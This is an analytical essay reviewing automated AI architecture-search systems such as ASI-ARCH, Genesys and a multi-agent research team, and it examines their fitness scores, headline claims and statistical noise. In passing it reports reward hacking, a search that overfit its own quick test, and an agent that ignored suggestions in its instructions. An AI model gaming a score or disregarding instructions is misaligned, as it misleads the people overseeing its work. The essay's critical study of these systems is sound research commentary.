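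ASI-ARCH is the best-known attempt to search this way. It started from DeltaNet and tried to improve it (Liu, Nan and colleagues, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, 2025). Much the same group described the run again in *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026).

People defined the space that ASI-ARCH searches, although they made it much larger than in classical searches. Liu and colleagues contrast the system with those searches, which they call limited to spaces that humans define, but their own instructions to ASI-ARCH also set limits. The system rewrites a single layer, and the network is a stack of copies of that layer, so ASI-ARCH can invent a new operation inside the layer but can't change how the layers fit together. The new layer must accept the same inputs and return the same kind of output as DeltaNet's, with the same vector length and number of heads. It must process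 text in chunks, and its computation must grow more slowly than the square of the text's length. The last rule excludes ordinary attention over the whole text, and with it the hybrids of DeltaNet and attention that had outperformed transformers in Yang's experiments.

### One round of ASI-ARCH

ASI-ARCH divides the work among a Researcher, an Engineer and an Analyst. These are roles for general-purpose language models, each with its own instructions and tools. The 2025 paper used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, neither of which was trained specifically for this job.

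Each round begins with the 50 highest-scoring designs so far. The program picks one of the top ten at random as the parent, which the Researcher will modify, and four designs from ranks 11 to 50 as examples. The Researcher sees the code and results of all five, along with summaries of the reasoning behind them. Another language model writes new summaries each round, so that the same history is described slightly differently and prompts different ideas.

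The Researcher writes both the code for the new layer and a "motivation", a short explanation of the change. Liu and colleagues gave both jobs to one agent because a separate agent that saw only the explanation might build something else. They describe the motivation as coming first, but in their published instructions they tell the agent to write the code and "only then" explain it. The motivation can still serve as a prediction because it is written before the training run, but it may also be a justification for code the model had already written, which would make it weaker evidence of understanding.

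The program then checks whether the proposal is novel. It finds the five earlier motivations most similar to the new one, and a language model decides whether the proposal is a real departure or a variation. If it is a variation, the Researcher has to try again and is told to draw on more distant fields, such as graph theory, thermodynamics or neuroscience. This check helps keep the system from spending money on the same idea twice. It compares the proposal only with the system's own history, so it does not show that an idea is new to science. It also compares motivations rather than code, so the same mechanism could pass twice under two descriptions.

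Another language model then checks the code for leaks from future tokens and for hidden quadratic complexity, and repairs what it can. It is instructed to be strict about these errors but lenient about unusual ideas, which is sensible because rejecting everything unfamiliar would defeat the purpose of the search.

Next, the Engineer trains a small network with the new layer. The network has 8 layers, vectors of length 256 and about 20 million weights, and it trains on a billion tokens. When the code crashes, the Engineer reads the error log, makes a small repair and starts again until training succeeds. An earlier system discarded designs that failed its automatic code checks. Repairing faulty code is better because discarding it tends to favour ideas that are easy to program.

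An automatic monitor stops a run early if the design takes two or three times as long to train as others or has a suspiciously low loss (the network's average error in predicting the next token). Liu and colleagues treat a loss more than 10% below DeltaNet's as proof of a leak and discard the design. DeltaNet's loss at this size was 4.57, so the cut-off was about 4.1. The rule would also discard a real improvement that large, though a leak is a much more likely explanation.

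The Analyst reads the training log and test results and compares them with the results of the baselines, the parent and the siblings (other designs made from the same parent). This comparison is a rough substitute for an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributed. If two siblings differ in both a gate and a convolution, their scores alone don't show which of the two caused a difference in performance.

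The Analyst ends by describing the design's weaknesses, and the program uses that description to search a knowledge base. To build the knowledge base, a language model read nearly 100 papers on linear attention and related designs and extracted a few entries from each. Xu and colleagues count about 150 entries in all. Each entry gives the problem a paper addressed, the method it proposed and its place in the history of the field.

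The model that wrote the entries also had to predict how each method would affect results on the tests that ASI-ARCH uses. Better long-range memory, for example, should raise the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting words from a long passage. If a design scores poorly on LAMBADA, the search can therefore find papers about memory. The program attaches the three closest entries to the design's record, and the Researcher reads them if it later works from that design.

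Many such rounds ran in parallel and shared one database. The program didn't update the pool for the first 200 designs, so that the search would not settle too early on variations of the first success. It then updated the pool after every 50 new designs.

### How a design earns its place in the pool

A design's rank depends on a number called its fitness:

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{LLM}_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

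The two $\Delta$ terms measure how much the design improves on DeltaNet in training loss and in average benchmark score. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for no difference. It is steep near the middle and flat at the ends, so it magnifies small improvements and limits the effect of large ones. For the last term, a language model scores each design from 1 to 10 for qualities such as originality, complexity and efficiency, and the program converts this score to a number between 0 and 1.

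Liu and colleagues added the judge to prevent reward hacking, in which a search raises its score without producing anything better. The judge can mark down a design that gains a few points just by being larger, but its mark makes up a third of the fitness score. To illustrate the size of that share with invented numbers, suppose that the program spreads marks of 1 to 10 evenly between 0 and 1, so that a 5 becomes 0.44 and a 10 becomes 1.

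| Design | Loss term | Benchmark term | Judge term | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: performs like DeltaNet, mark of 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| B: performs like DeltaNet, mark of 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| C: clearly better than DeltaNet, mark of 5 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Design B is no better than A at anything measurable, yet the judge's score alone raises its fitness by 0.185 and puts it ahead of C. Improving A's loss could not raise its fitness as much, because the loss term can rise only from 0.50 towards 1, which adds at most 0.167.

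Such a large disagreement between the judge and the measurements is probably rare, because the judge is also given the measurements. But the judge's influence should grow as the search goes on. Once most of the pool far outperforms DeltaNet, the sigmoid squeezes their performance terms together, so the judge's scores affect the ranking more. Xu and colleagues describe the run as driven by benchmarks early on and by "broader subjective refinement" later, which they regard as the intended behaviour.

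*A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that a judge of this kind may reward persuasive writing, and that the paper offers no evidence that the judge's marks are consistent. The post carries a moderators' notice of insufficient quality, so its opinion counts for little, but anyone can check the paper for that evidence. Liu's group anchored the scale with DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet, the human-designed successor with a fading memory, at 10. These two anchors don't show that the judge would give the same design the same mark twice. Because the top mark is set at a design that people had already made, the judge also can't mark a better one any higher. And since Gated DeltaNet is DeltaNet with a gate added, the scale may have biased the search towards gates.

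### From 1,773 designs to five

The judge mostly affects which designs have descendants. To reach the later stages, a design had to beat DeltaNet in the measurements.

ASI-ARCH ran 1,773 experiments on small networks, which took about 10,000 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor), or between five and six per design. To save time, it used only 500 questions from each benchmark. Liu and colleagues counted 1,350 designs, or 76% of those tried, that had both a lower loss and a higher benchmark score than DeltaNet. Requiring both improvements therefore ruled out only about a quarter of the designs.

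They then dropped designs that were too complex or had too many weights. Size matters because a larger network tends to do better whatever its architecture. According to the 2025 paper, most designs had between 400 and 600 million weights. This presumably refers to the designs at full size, since the exploratory networks had about 20 million. The baseline, DeltaNet, has 340 million at full size, so a typical design seems to have been larger.

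About 400 designs went on to a second test, which used larger networks trained on a billion tokens each and took another 10,000 GPU-hours. Of these designs, 106 "achieved state-of-the-art results", but only in comparison with a few human-designed linear-attention models trained in the same small setting. *ASI-Evolve* describes the 106 simply as designs that surpassed DeltaNet.

The list of 106 also includes at least one design that the stated rule should have eliminated in the first round. As a small network, SpectralContextMixer had a loss of 5.15, worse than DeltaNet's 4.57, and a benchmark score of 36.17, slightly below DeltaNet's 36.23. This suggests that nobody checked every entry in the final list, though one such entry does not discredit the rest.

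Liu's group chose five of the winners for a longer test with 340 million weights and 15 billion tokens. Xu and colleagues, who count 105 winners rather than 106, report a further test of the same five designs with about 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens.

Xu and colleagues take their headline result from the tests at this larger size, where the best finalist, FusionGatedFIRNet, averaged 0.97 percentage points more than DeltaNet across the benchmarks. Mamba2, a human-designed model, averaged 0.34 points more than DeltaNet, so they describe the AI system's gain as nearly three times that of recent human work. The ratio is a little misleading, because Mamba2 comes from another family of models and did not begin as an attempt to improve DeltaNet. Its lead therefore does not measure how much people improved DeltaNet when they tried.

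### A winning design

PathGateFusionNet, another of the five finalists, keeps DeltaNet's memory and adds other routes around it. In DeltaNet, a token gets its information about earlier text mainly from the memory matrix. In PathGateFusionNet, four paths run side by side:

- a copy path, which passes the token's own content through unchanged
- a short-range path, which mixes in the last few tokens
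- a long-range path, which mixes in tokens from further back
- the delta-rule path, which reads from the memory matrix as DeltaNet does

In closely related designs from the same run, the short-range and long-range paths are convolutions. A convolution over text combines each token with a fixed number of earlier ones, using the same learned weights at every position. It is good at local patterns such as common phrases, but it can't look up a particular fact the way a memory can.

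A router decides how much each path contributes. It first divides a budget between the copy path and everything else, and then divides the rest among the other three. Leaving out some details, the output for token $t$ is

$$o_t = g\,x_t + (1-g)\,(p_1 s_t + p_2 l_t + p_3 m_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the copied content, and $s_t$, $l_t$ and $m_t$ come from the short-range path, the long-range path and the memory. The network computes the shares $g$, $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, and the last three add up to 1. Suppose a token refers to something mentioned many pages ago. The router might set $g = 0.2$ and divide the remaining 0.8 in the proportions 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The memory would then supply 56% of the output, the copy path 20%, the long-range path 16% and the short-range path 8%. In the middle of a stock phrase, the short-range path might get most of the weight.

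Liu and colleagues present the two-stage router as a way to resolve the trade-off between local and global reasoning. In this simplified form, it allows no new mixtures, since a router that split the budget four ways in a single step could produce the same shares. The two stages can only change how easily training finds a good split, because the network learns separately how much context a token needs and which kind.

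Routers like this have a known weakness called gate collapse. If one path is useful early in training, the router may give it all the weight, and the other paths are then never trained enough to become useful. PathGateFusionNet counters this with a small connection that is always on. HierGateNet, another finalist, guarantees each path a minimum share of the weight, which the network adjusts to the context.

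PathGateFusionNet adds extra paths to DeltaNet's computation, so at the same size it should need more calculation per token, although the total still grows in proportion to the length of the text. Liu's group did not write the specialised low-level code that fast models need, or report a direct comparison of efficiency. Xu and colleagues warn that the designs may not match the speed of the best human-engineered models. This is a serious gap because people use linear attention mainly to save time and memory.

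### From an "AlphaGo moment" to a "promising step"

The 2025 paper called ASI-ARCH the first demonstration of "artificial superintelligence for AI research". It compared the system's designs to Move 37, a move DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later admired it.

Move 37 is a poor comparison for these architectures. The LessWrong post calls the winning designs "Swiss-army-knife stacks" of familiar parts, effective but not deep. The description is harsh, but it fits PathGateFusionNet fairly well. A specialist could have read its formula without being baffled. AlphaGo also won the game in which it played Move 37, whereas the evidence for these architectures consists of differences of a point or two between small networks.

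Liu and colleagues also announced a "scaling law" of scientific discovery, based on a graph in which the running total of winning designs rose in nearly a straight line with the hours of computing used. According to the post, one line from one search is not a law. Any running total rises in a straight line if successes come at a steady rate, as the count of heads does in a long series of coin tosses. Here the rate was about one winner per 190 GPU-hours, which is useful to know for anyone who wants more designs of this standard. But every design had to meet the same standard, so the line does not show that more computing leads to bigger discoveries.

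The paper's evidence that the search learned as it went has a similar weakness. Liu's group cite the rising average fitness of the top 50 designs, but when a program keeps the best 50 from a growing collection, that average can't fall, even if every new design is random. The loss and benchmark scores of the top 50 improved as well, but the program had used both to select them.

*ASI-Evolve* makes more modest claims. It calls itself "a promising step" and offers "early evidence" that AI can carry out research on AI, and its account of the architecture search mentions neither Move 37 nor a law of discovery. It presents ASI-ARCH's cycle as a general method and applies it to two more parts of AI development. The system wrote rules for cleaning training data, and a model trained on the cleaned data averaged 3.96 points higher on 18 benchmarks. It also modified a reinforcement-learning algorithm,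 which improved a model's scores on several mathematics tests.

Both papers report the same search, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Both report 1,773 rounds and the same five finalists, and their estimates of where the ideas came from agree to a tenth of a percentage point. Five of the seven people who wrote the 2025 paper also wrote *ASI-Evolve*. The larger networks test the five designs further, but the people who found the designs ran those tests.

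The figure 1,350 also means different things in the two papers. In the 2025 paper, it is the number of designs that beat DeltaNet in the first stage. Xu and colleagues write that the system "generated 1,350 candidates across 1,773 exploration rounds", which would mean that 423 rounds produced no candidate, and would leave unclear how many of the 1,350 beat DeltaNet. The most likely explanation is a careless summary, since Liu's group had called the designs that passed "promising candidates". Until the group clarifies this, only the 2025 paper supports the 76% success rate.

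*ASI-Evolve* describes its three applications together as a closed loop for AI self-improvement, but neither paper reports the step that would make the loop recursive, which is using a winning architecture to build the model that proposes the next one. The 2025 run used OpenAI's models throughout. After 1,773 rounds, they had a longer record of experiments to read but were otherwise no better at designing architectures. People also chose DeltaNet as the starting point, selected the papers for the knowledge base, wrote the fitness formula and picked the five finalists.

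## What decides whether such a search makes progress?

Researchers can't tell which rules mattered from a single search under one set of rules. They have to change part of the setup, such as the score or how the program picks the next design, and run the search again. Several groups have now done this. Another group recorded one agent's ten weeks of experiments, including every time people intervened.

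### Getting code that works

Testing a design provides little information if its code crashes, so progress depends first on how often the language model writes working code. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) describes Genesys, a system built around this problem. Genesys starts from five human-made designs, including the transformer and Mamba2, and represents each one as a tree of units. These units are pieces of code that all take in and return the same kind of data, so the system can swap one for another.

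Genesys takes its operations from genetic programming, which evolves programs by altering and recombining their parts. A language model rewrites one unit of an existing design in 75% of cases, combines units from two designs in 20%, and writes a design from scratch in 5%.

The tree also lets the model write a design one unit at a time. Suppose a design has five units and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. If it has to write the whole design at once, all five are right in about 8% of attempts, so it writes about 64 units on average before it succeeds. If the program keeps every unit that passes its checks, the model needs to write only about eight.

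Cheng and colleagues tested several versions of the system on the same 100 proposals:

| Version | Valid designs | Average lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 181 |
| Whole design written at once | 73% | 75 |
| No automatic checker | 30% | 167 |
| One direct prompt | about 6% | 49 |

They credit the genetic-programming approach with raising the rate of valid code by about 86 percentage points over direct prompting. But the system still produced valid code 73% of the time without writing unit by unit, so most of the improvement seems to come from checking the code and letting the model try again. Writing unit by unit mainly helped the system produce more complex designs. Direct prompting cost about a fiftieth as much per proposal, so it was cheaper per valid design despite its failures, but the valid designs were often trivial.

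### Deciding what to train

Genesys trains most designs only as very small networks. The plan was to train 1,000 networks with 14 million weights on 0.7 billion tokens each, then fewer at each larger size, up to five with 350 million weights on 50 billion tokens each. Cheng and colleagues call this a ladder of scales. The compute needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so one run at the largest size takes about as much compute as 1,800 at the smallest. The five largest runs together still take about nine times as much as the 1,000 smallest combined. The ladder will usually reject a design that works well only in large networks.

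The results of these runs also guide the search. Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured how much the average benchmark score improved over the first 300 designs. The score improved by 4.1% with the full system, 3.4% without access to research papers, and 2.2% without test results to guide the system's choices. It improved by only 0.01% when the system could build on the five human designs but never on its own earlier designs.

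Genesys produced 1,162 designs and trained 1,062 of them. Its headline result is that on six of nine benchmarks, at least one of five machine designs beat all five human designs it was compared with. If all ten designs were equally good, this would happen on about half of the benchmarks by chance. No single machine design beat all the human ones on more than three benchmarks. The best machine design had an average score of 61.81%, compared with 61.78% for the transformer. Genesys therefore roughly matched the human designs it started from, which is still impressive for a program that wrote its own designs.

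### Choosing who gets the next experiment

Yujian Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, ran their search with a team of sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra. (Yixiu Liu, of the ASI-ARCH paper, is a different person.) Each copy, or "researcher", received a profile of about 2,000 words on one field, such as Bayesian filtering, a way to update an estimate as evidence arrives. The researchers shared all their results but kept private notes.

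The team had 80 iterations to improve on Gated DeltaNet-2, a human design that controls erasing and writing separately. In each iteration, one researcher agent proposed a change and two reviewer agents assessed it. If the change passed, another agent wrote the code and trained a network with about 150 million weights. The researcher then recorded what it had learned from the result. A design's score, called its utility, was its average improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2 in predicting text, answering common-sense questions and retrieving facts from a long text, after the three improvements were scaled to be comparable.

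Researchers earned a reward only for beating the best design so far, and a formula called the discounted upper confidence bound used these rewards to choose who went next. It gives researcher $i$ the score

$$A_i = \bar{r}_i + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln \sum_k N_k}{N_i}}$$

and picks the researcher with the highest one. $N_i$ is the number of iterations the researcher has completed, with older ones counting for less. An iteration has a weight of $\gamma^n$ once $n$ more have finished, and $\gamma = 2^{-1/32}$, so its weight halves every 32 iterations. $\bar{r}_i$ is the researcher's average reward, calculated with the same weights, and $\sum_k N_k$ adds up the weights for the whole team. The constant $c$, set at 0.25, determines how much the formula favours researchers who have had few chances.

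Suppose the team has completed 33 iterations, which gives a total weight of 23.8. Researcher A earned nothing in iteration 1 and 0.30 in iteration 33. These have weights of 0.5 and 1, so $N_A = 1.5$ and the average reward is 0.20. Researcher B worked only in iteration 2 and earned nothing, so $N_B = 0.51$. Their scores are

$$A_A = 0.20 + 0.25\sqrt{3.17/1.5} = 0.56 \qquad A_B = 0 + 0.25\sqrt{3.17/0.51} = 0.62$$

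The formula picks B, which has achieved nothing but has barely been tried. If A's latest reward had been 0.45, A's score would have been 0.66 and A would have continued.

### Context-First DeltaNet

The team's best design, Context-First DeltaNet, appeared in iteration 68. Gated DeltaNet-2, like DeltaNet, keeps its memory in a matrix $S$ and retrieves content from it according to the query. The new design adds a vector $m$ that contributes the same content to every query, so information relevant throughout the text can be stored separately from information tied to a particular key, which can stay in the matrix.

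When a token arrives with key $k$ and value $v$, the two memories predict the value together. The network then corrects the vector first and leaves the remaining error to the matrix. Without the gates and some scaling factors, the steps are

$$\begin{aligned}
\delta &= v - (S k + w\,m) \\
m' &= m + w\,\delta \\
\delta' &= v - (S k + w\,m') \\
S' &= S + \delta' k^\top
\end{aligned}$$

where $w$ is the weight given to the vector. Take single numbers instead of vectors, with both memories empty, $w = 0.3$, $k = 1$ and $v = 10$. The first error is 10, so $m'$ becomes 3 and contributes $0.3 \times 3 = 0.9$ to the prediction. The remaining error of 9.1 goes into the matrix. Every later query then gets 0.9 from the vector, but only a matching query gets the full 9.1 from the matrix.

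In the complete design, the vector absorbs less than 1% of each error at the start of training, and the formula limits its share to about 16%, so the matrix still absorbs most of the error.

Four researchers contributed to the design. A specialist in linear attention added the vector, building on a published idea, and two others adjusted how the memories worked together. One revision corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved text prediction but reduced performance on common sense and retrieval. A researcher with a profile on predictive representations concluded that the order was wrong and reversed it.

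Liu and colleagues then trained a version of the design with about 1.3 billion weights. They gave every architecture the same amount of computing, so those that needed more computing per token were trained on fewer tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the next word, so lower is better. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Design | Tokens (billions) | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Common sense | Finding planted facts | Finding facts in real text |
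|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.7 | 55.0 | 33.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 99.2 | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 32.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 87.2 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.7 | 66.9 | 32.5 |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 87.2 | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.5 | 67.3 | 33.4 |

The machine design came first in every column, and the comparison is fairer than most because the designs used matched amounts of computing. The margins are small, though. On common sense, the machine design leads the official baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, by 1.9 points, but the baseline is weak there, and the lead over the best human design is only 0.6. Liu and colleagues list only one training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), so it's hard to know how much of the lead is luck.

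The design's retrieval lead over Gated DeltaNet-2 also shrank outside the search. On the quick test that formed part of the utility, the design scored 50.0% and Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 28.9%. On the full test at the same network size, the scores were 29.8% and 25.8%, so the search had partly found a design that suited its own quick test.

### What the organisation of the team added

To find out which parts of the arrangement helped, Liu and colleagues reran the search with one part removed or changed. They kept the language model, the number of iterations and the training budget per design the same.

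| Arrangement | Best utility |
|---|---|
| Full team | 1.04 |
| Researchers take turns in a fixed order | 0.76 |
| No private memory | 0.56 |
| No disciplinary profiles | 0.54 |

Gated DeltaNet-2 has a utility of 0 by definition, and Kimi Delta Attention scored −0.59. Removing the profiles or the private memory therefore lowered utility by almost as much as the gap between those two human designs. The team without profiles found its best design in iteration 22 and never improved on it, while the full team was still improving in iteration 68.

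Some of these seemingly large differences may be selection noise, because each utility is the best of more than 60 noisy measurements from a single search. The full team found the best design, but it did not make improvements more often in the same searches. Of its designs that built on an earlier design and had complete results, 9 of 41 scored higher than the design they came from, compared with 15 of 46 with a fixed order and 12 of 42 without profiles.

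It's also unclear why the profiles helped. They made the researchers different from one another, but they also gave each one 2,000 words of expert advice. A search in which all sixteen received the same profile would help separate these effects.

The choice of score also changed the result. In another search, the score counted only text prediction. The winner had a lower LAMBADA perplexity than Context-First DeltaNet at the same small size (46.4 against 52.3), but it was worse on WikiText, common sense and finding planted facts.

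### When an agent gets stuck

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a single agent at University College Dublin through about 100 experiments and 2,400 GPU-hours as it tried to improve an unusual vision transformer. An image network represents a picture as a stack of maps called channels, each responding to some kind of pattern. Attention in a vision transformer ordinarily compares different places in the picture, but in this one it could compare only channels.

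The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images used in early architecture searches, from 69.67% to 96.59%. Its first experiment supplied 21.4 of those 26.9 points, about 80%, by adding a feedforward sublayer, a small network that processes each token separately after attention. Almost every transformer has one, so leaving it out was an obvious omission in the design people had given the agent. The addition is recorded in the experiment log as a change of settings, which suggests that the component already existed in the program and the agent only had to switch it on.

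Progress then slowed sharply. Nine of the first 13 experiments succeeded, but only six of the next 29 did, with an average gain of 0.17 points. The agent kept proposing plausible adjustments to settings and didn't recognise that this kind of change could bring little further improvement.

Safdar and Saadeldin attribute much of this to the workflow. After each experiment, the agent kept the change only if accuracy rose, which amounts to hill climbing. If two changes each lower accuracy by 0.2 points but together raise it by a full point, an agent that tests one change at a time will discard both. It also can't go back to an older design and develop it in another direction. Liu's team had more freedom, and built its best design from a revision that had made two of three measures worse.

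The argument is convincing up to a point, but Safdar and Saadeldin never ran the agent under another rule. They also found that the agent was sometimes more cautious than the rule required. After a bold idea failed, it returned to small changes for several experiments, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. Late in the run it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the same design.

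The agent's own experiments showed that deeper networks beat wider ones of the same size, and that removing the feedforward sublayers hurt performance. They also showed that one attention head (a single set of queries, keys and values) worked better than several. This went against the usual advice for vision transformers, but Safdar and Saadeldin note that an earlier channel-attention design had used a single head for the same reason. They leave open whether the agent rediscovered such results or repeated patterns from its training data.

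It also ignored several suggestions in its instructions, including training the network to imitate a larger one and using linear attention between channels. Ignoring them may not have hurt its results much. When people later pushed it towards linear attention, its one direct attempt lowered accuracy by 14.7 points.

People intervened throughout the run:

| When | What people did |
|---|---|
| At the start | Set the question, the limits on the design, the computing budget and the workflow |
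| During phase 1 (CIFAR-10) | Told the agent to stop after submitting a job instead of watching the queue |
| After 42 experiments | Gave it access to research papers, allowed changes to the code and required a source or an explicit statement that the idea was its own |
| Before phase 2 (CIFAR-100) | Allowed a larger network, set a harder task and told it to retune its training settings |
| During phase 2 | Pointed out a plateau and told it to prioritise structural changes |
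| During phase 2 | Made it read its full log at the start of each session and introduced a summary document that it wrote itself |
| Before phase 3 | Demanded bolder ideas and a check of their novelty, and listed five possible directions |
| At the start of phase 3 | Switched to ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and set the testing procedure |
| After 18 experiments in phase 3 | Ended the run |

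Safdar and Saadeldin describe these interventions as strategic and credit the agent with every tactical decision, but the two are hard to separate. When people listed five directions, the agent tried versions of all five. After people gave it papers and permission to change the code, the share of experiments that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose by another 1.5 points. The agent received the papers and the permission together, so nobody can say how much the papers contributed.

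More help did not guarantee more progress. On ImageNet, the agent's 18 experiments raised accuracy only from 77.65% to 77.91%, while the network grew from 22 million to 27 million weights.

### Letting a model define the options

In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model defines the options for a classical evolutionary search, a job that people normally do. The model designs a network, tests up to 160 versions of it and picks the best. It then divides that network into slots and writes several alternatives for each. The evolutionary search then looks for the best combination of these alternatives.

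The method beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, mostly involving images and signals. On one of the tasks, CIFARTile, which uses pictures made of four smaller ones, the first network the language model proposed had an error rate of 69.6%. Tuning only the training settings reduced this to 57.2%, but letting the model redesign the network as well reduced it to 11.2%. This is good evidence that the model contributed more than well-chosen settings.

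The model's own proposals eventually stopped improving, much as the Dublin agent's had. Switching to evolutionary search at that point sometimes gave better results than asking the model for more designs. Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks. Evolutionary search significantly improved on the model's design in three tasks, including CIFARTile, where the average error fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, and gave no improvement in the other three. A language model seems good at finding a strong design quickly, while a mechanical search is sometimes better at testing how the design's parts combine.

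The options mattered more than the search method. Random choice among the model's options reached an error of 11.3% on CIFARTile after 160 tests, compared with 69.1% after 1,000 tests for random choice in einspace, a very broad space that people had defined. The choice of model also mattered. All five language models that Jeong and colleagues tried could design a good first network, but two of the weaker ones sometimes failed to write a usable set of alternatives.

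### How much comes from the model?

These experiments don't support crediting a single percentage of the progress to the model or the workflow, because their contributions multiply rather than add. Genesys made almost no progress when a capable model couldn't build on its own results, and an excellent workflow would produce nothing without a model that can write new designs.

The comparison by Liu and colleagues comes closest to a measurement. The model stayed the same throughout, and removing either the profiles or the private memory cut the best gain roughly in half. This suggests that about half of the gain depended on an arrangement people had devised, but the estimate is rough because each arrangement was searched only once. The other half is still substantial, since the team without profiles beat a recent human design by 0.54 using only proposals the model had written.

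Most of the improvement in the Dublin result came from a standard component missing from the researchers' starting design, so people should get more of the credit, or at least discovery should get less. Jeong's results support giving people less credit, because a language model defined the options better than people had on several tasks, and defining the options used to be the most important human contribution to architecture search.

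If models continue to take over such jobs, people will only set the goal and the score. That work takes few hours but has a large effect on the outcome, as the search that rewarded only text prediction showed. It is also the hardest part to hand over. All of these searches had a score that a program could compute after each training run, but much of research has no such score.

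## Are the reported gains real, and do they hold at larger scale?

When a search tests many designs and keeps the one with the highest score, that score usually overstates how good the design is, because it is likely to be partly due to luck. This selection noise grows with the number of designs tested.

### How much can luck add?

In ASI-ARCH's first stage, each small network answered 500 questions from each of eight tests. DeltaNet gets about 32% right at this size. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a score, and for one test it is

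$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.68}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 percentage points. Averaging eight tests lets some of the errors cancel, which divides this by $\sqrt{8}$ and leaves about 0.74 points.

If all 1,773 designs were exactly as good as DeltaNet and their errors were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest score would on average be about 3.4 standard errors above the mean. The best-scoring design would therefore look about 2.5 points better than DeltaNet by chance. With only ten designs, it would look 1.1 points better.

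For ASI-ARCH, 2.5 points is probably too high an estimate of the lead that chance alone would produce. The designs presumably all answered the same 500 questions, so an easy set would raise every score, including DeltaNet's, without affecting the comparison. Similar networks also tend to fail on the same questions. If the designs shared half of their chance variance, the best of 1,773 equally good ones would lead by about 1.8 points. However, training adds some chance variation too, because the same design scores differently when trained from a different seed.

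A retest with fresh questions and a newly trained network removes the effect, because the luck doesn't carry over. If a design is really one point better than DeltaNet and luck added two points to its first score, it will lead by three points in the search but, on average, by only one in the retest. Retesting a hundred designs and again reporting only the best would bring back some of this inflation.

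### From small networks to larger ones

ASI-ARCH's second stage was partly a retest of this kind. It used newly trained networks with 340 million weights and the complete tests, which presumably included the original 500 questions. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the first ASI-ARCH paper, reports that about 150 designs entered this stage and 105 succeeded. The first version reported that about 400 entered.

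All 105 designs beat DeltaNet's average score on seven tests by more than a point. If only 150 designs entered, luck alone is very unlikely to explain this, so such changes probably do improve on DeltaNet in short training runs. Some of the gain may come from size, since many of the designs had more weights.

The designs' ranking by score, however, did not hold at the larger size. As small networks, the 13 highest-scoring winners averaged 39.4% and the 13 lowest-scoring averaged 36.5%. At 340 million weights, the same two groups averaged 43.51% and 43.48%. The list leaves out designs that failed at the larger size, which would weaken any relationship, but the gap still shrank from about three points to almost zero. The ranking by training loss held up better. The ten designs with the lowest loss as small networks averaged 3.425 at the larger size, compared with 3.448 for the ten with the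 highest. DeltaNet's loss was 3.506.

The five finalists were then trained as networks with 1.3 billion weights on 15 billion tokens of text. (*ASI-Evolve* gives 100 billion tokens, but that seems to be the size of the collection the text came from. The reported number of training steps works out at about 15.7 billion.) On the same seven tests, FusionGatedFIRNet's lead over DeltaNet was 3.1 points as a small network, 2.9 at 340 million weights and 1.4 at 1.3 billion. PathGateFusionNet's lead fell from 2.5 points at 340 million weights to 0.7 at 1.3 billion. Some of that fall may be due to lucky scores at the smaller sizes that did not repeat. Some may be real, because a design that learns faster at first can lose its advantage when every network trains for longer.

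### The finalists on old and new tests

Xu and colleagues also ran the largest networks on six tests that were not used in the search. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Design | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
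| HierGateNet | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

FusionGatedFIRNet's reported gain of 0.97 points combines a gain of 1.52 points on the tests that guided the search with a gain of 0.25 on new tests. Across all five designs, the average gain was 0.77 points on the old tests and 0.29 on the new ones. Xu and colleagues take the 0.29-point gain as confirmation that the search did not just overfit the tests that guided it.

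A difference of 0.29 points is weak evidence for that reading. One of the new tests, QA4MRE, seems to have only 120 questions, because every score on it is a multiple of 1/120. FusionGatedFIRNet got 46 of them right and DeltaNet got 48. If FusionGatedFIRNet had answered two more correctly, its lead on the new tests would have risen from 0.25 to 0.53 points. The standard error of one network's score on a test this short is about 4.5 points, which adds 0.7 points of uncertainty to the six-test average.

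The new tests may also be bad at revealing an improvement. On several of them, every network scored so low that it may have been doing little better than guessing, and on SciQ they all scored near 90%. The shrinking gain therefore does not prove overfitting either.

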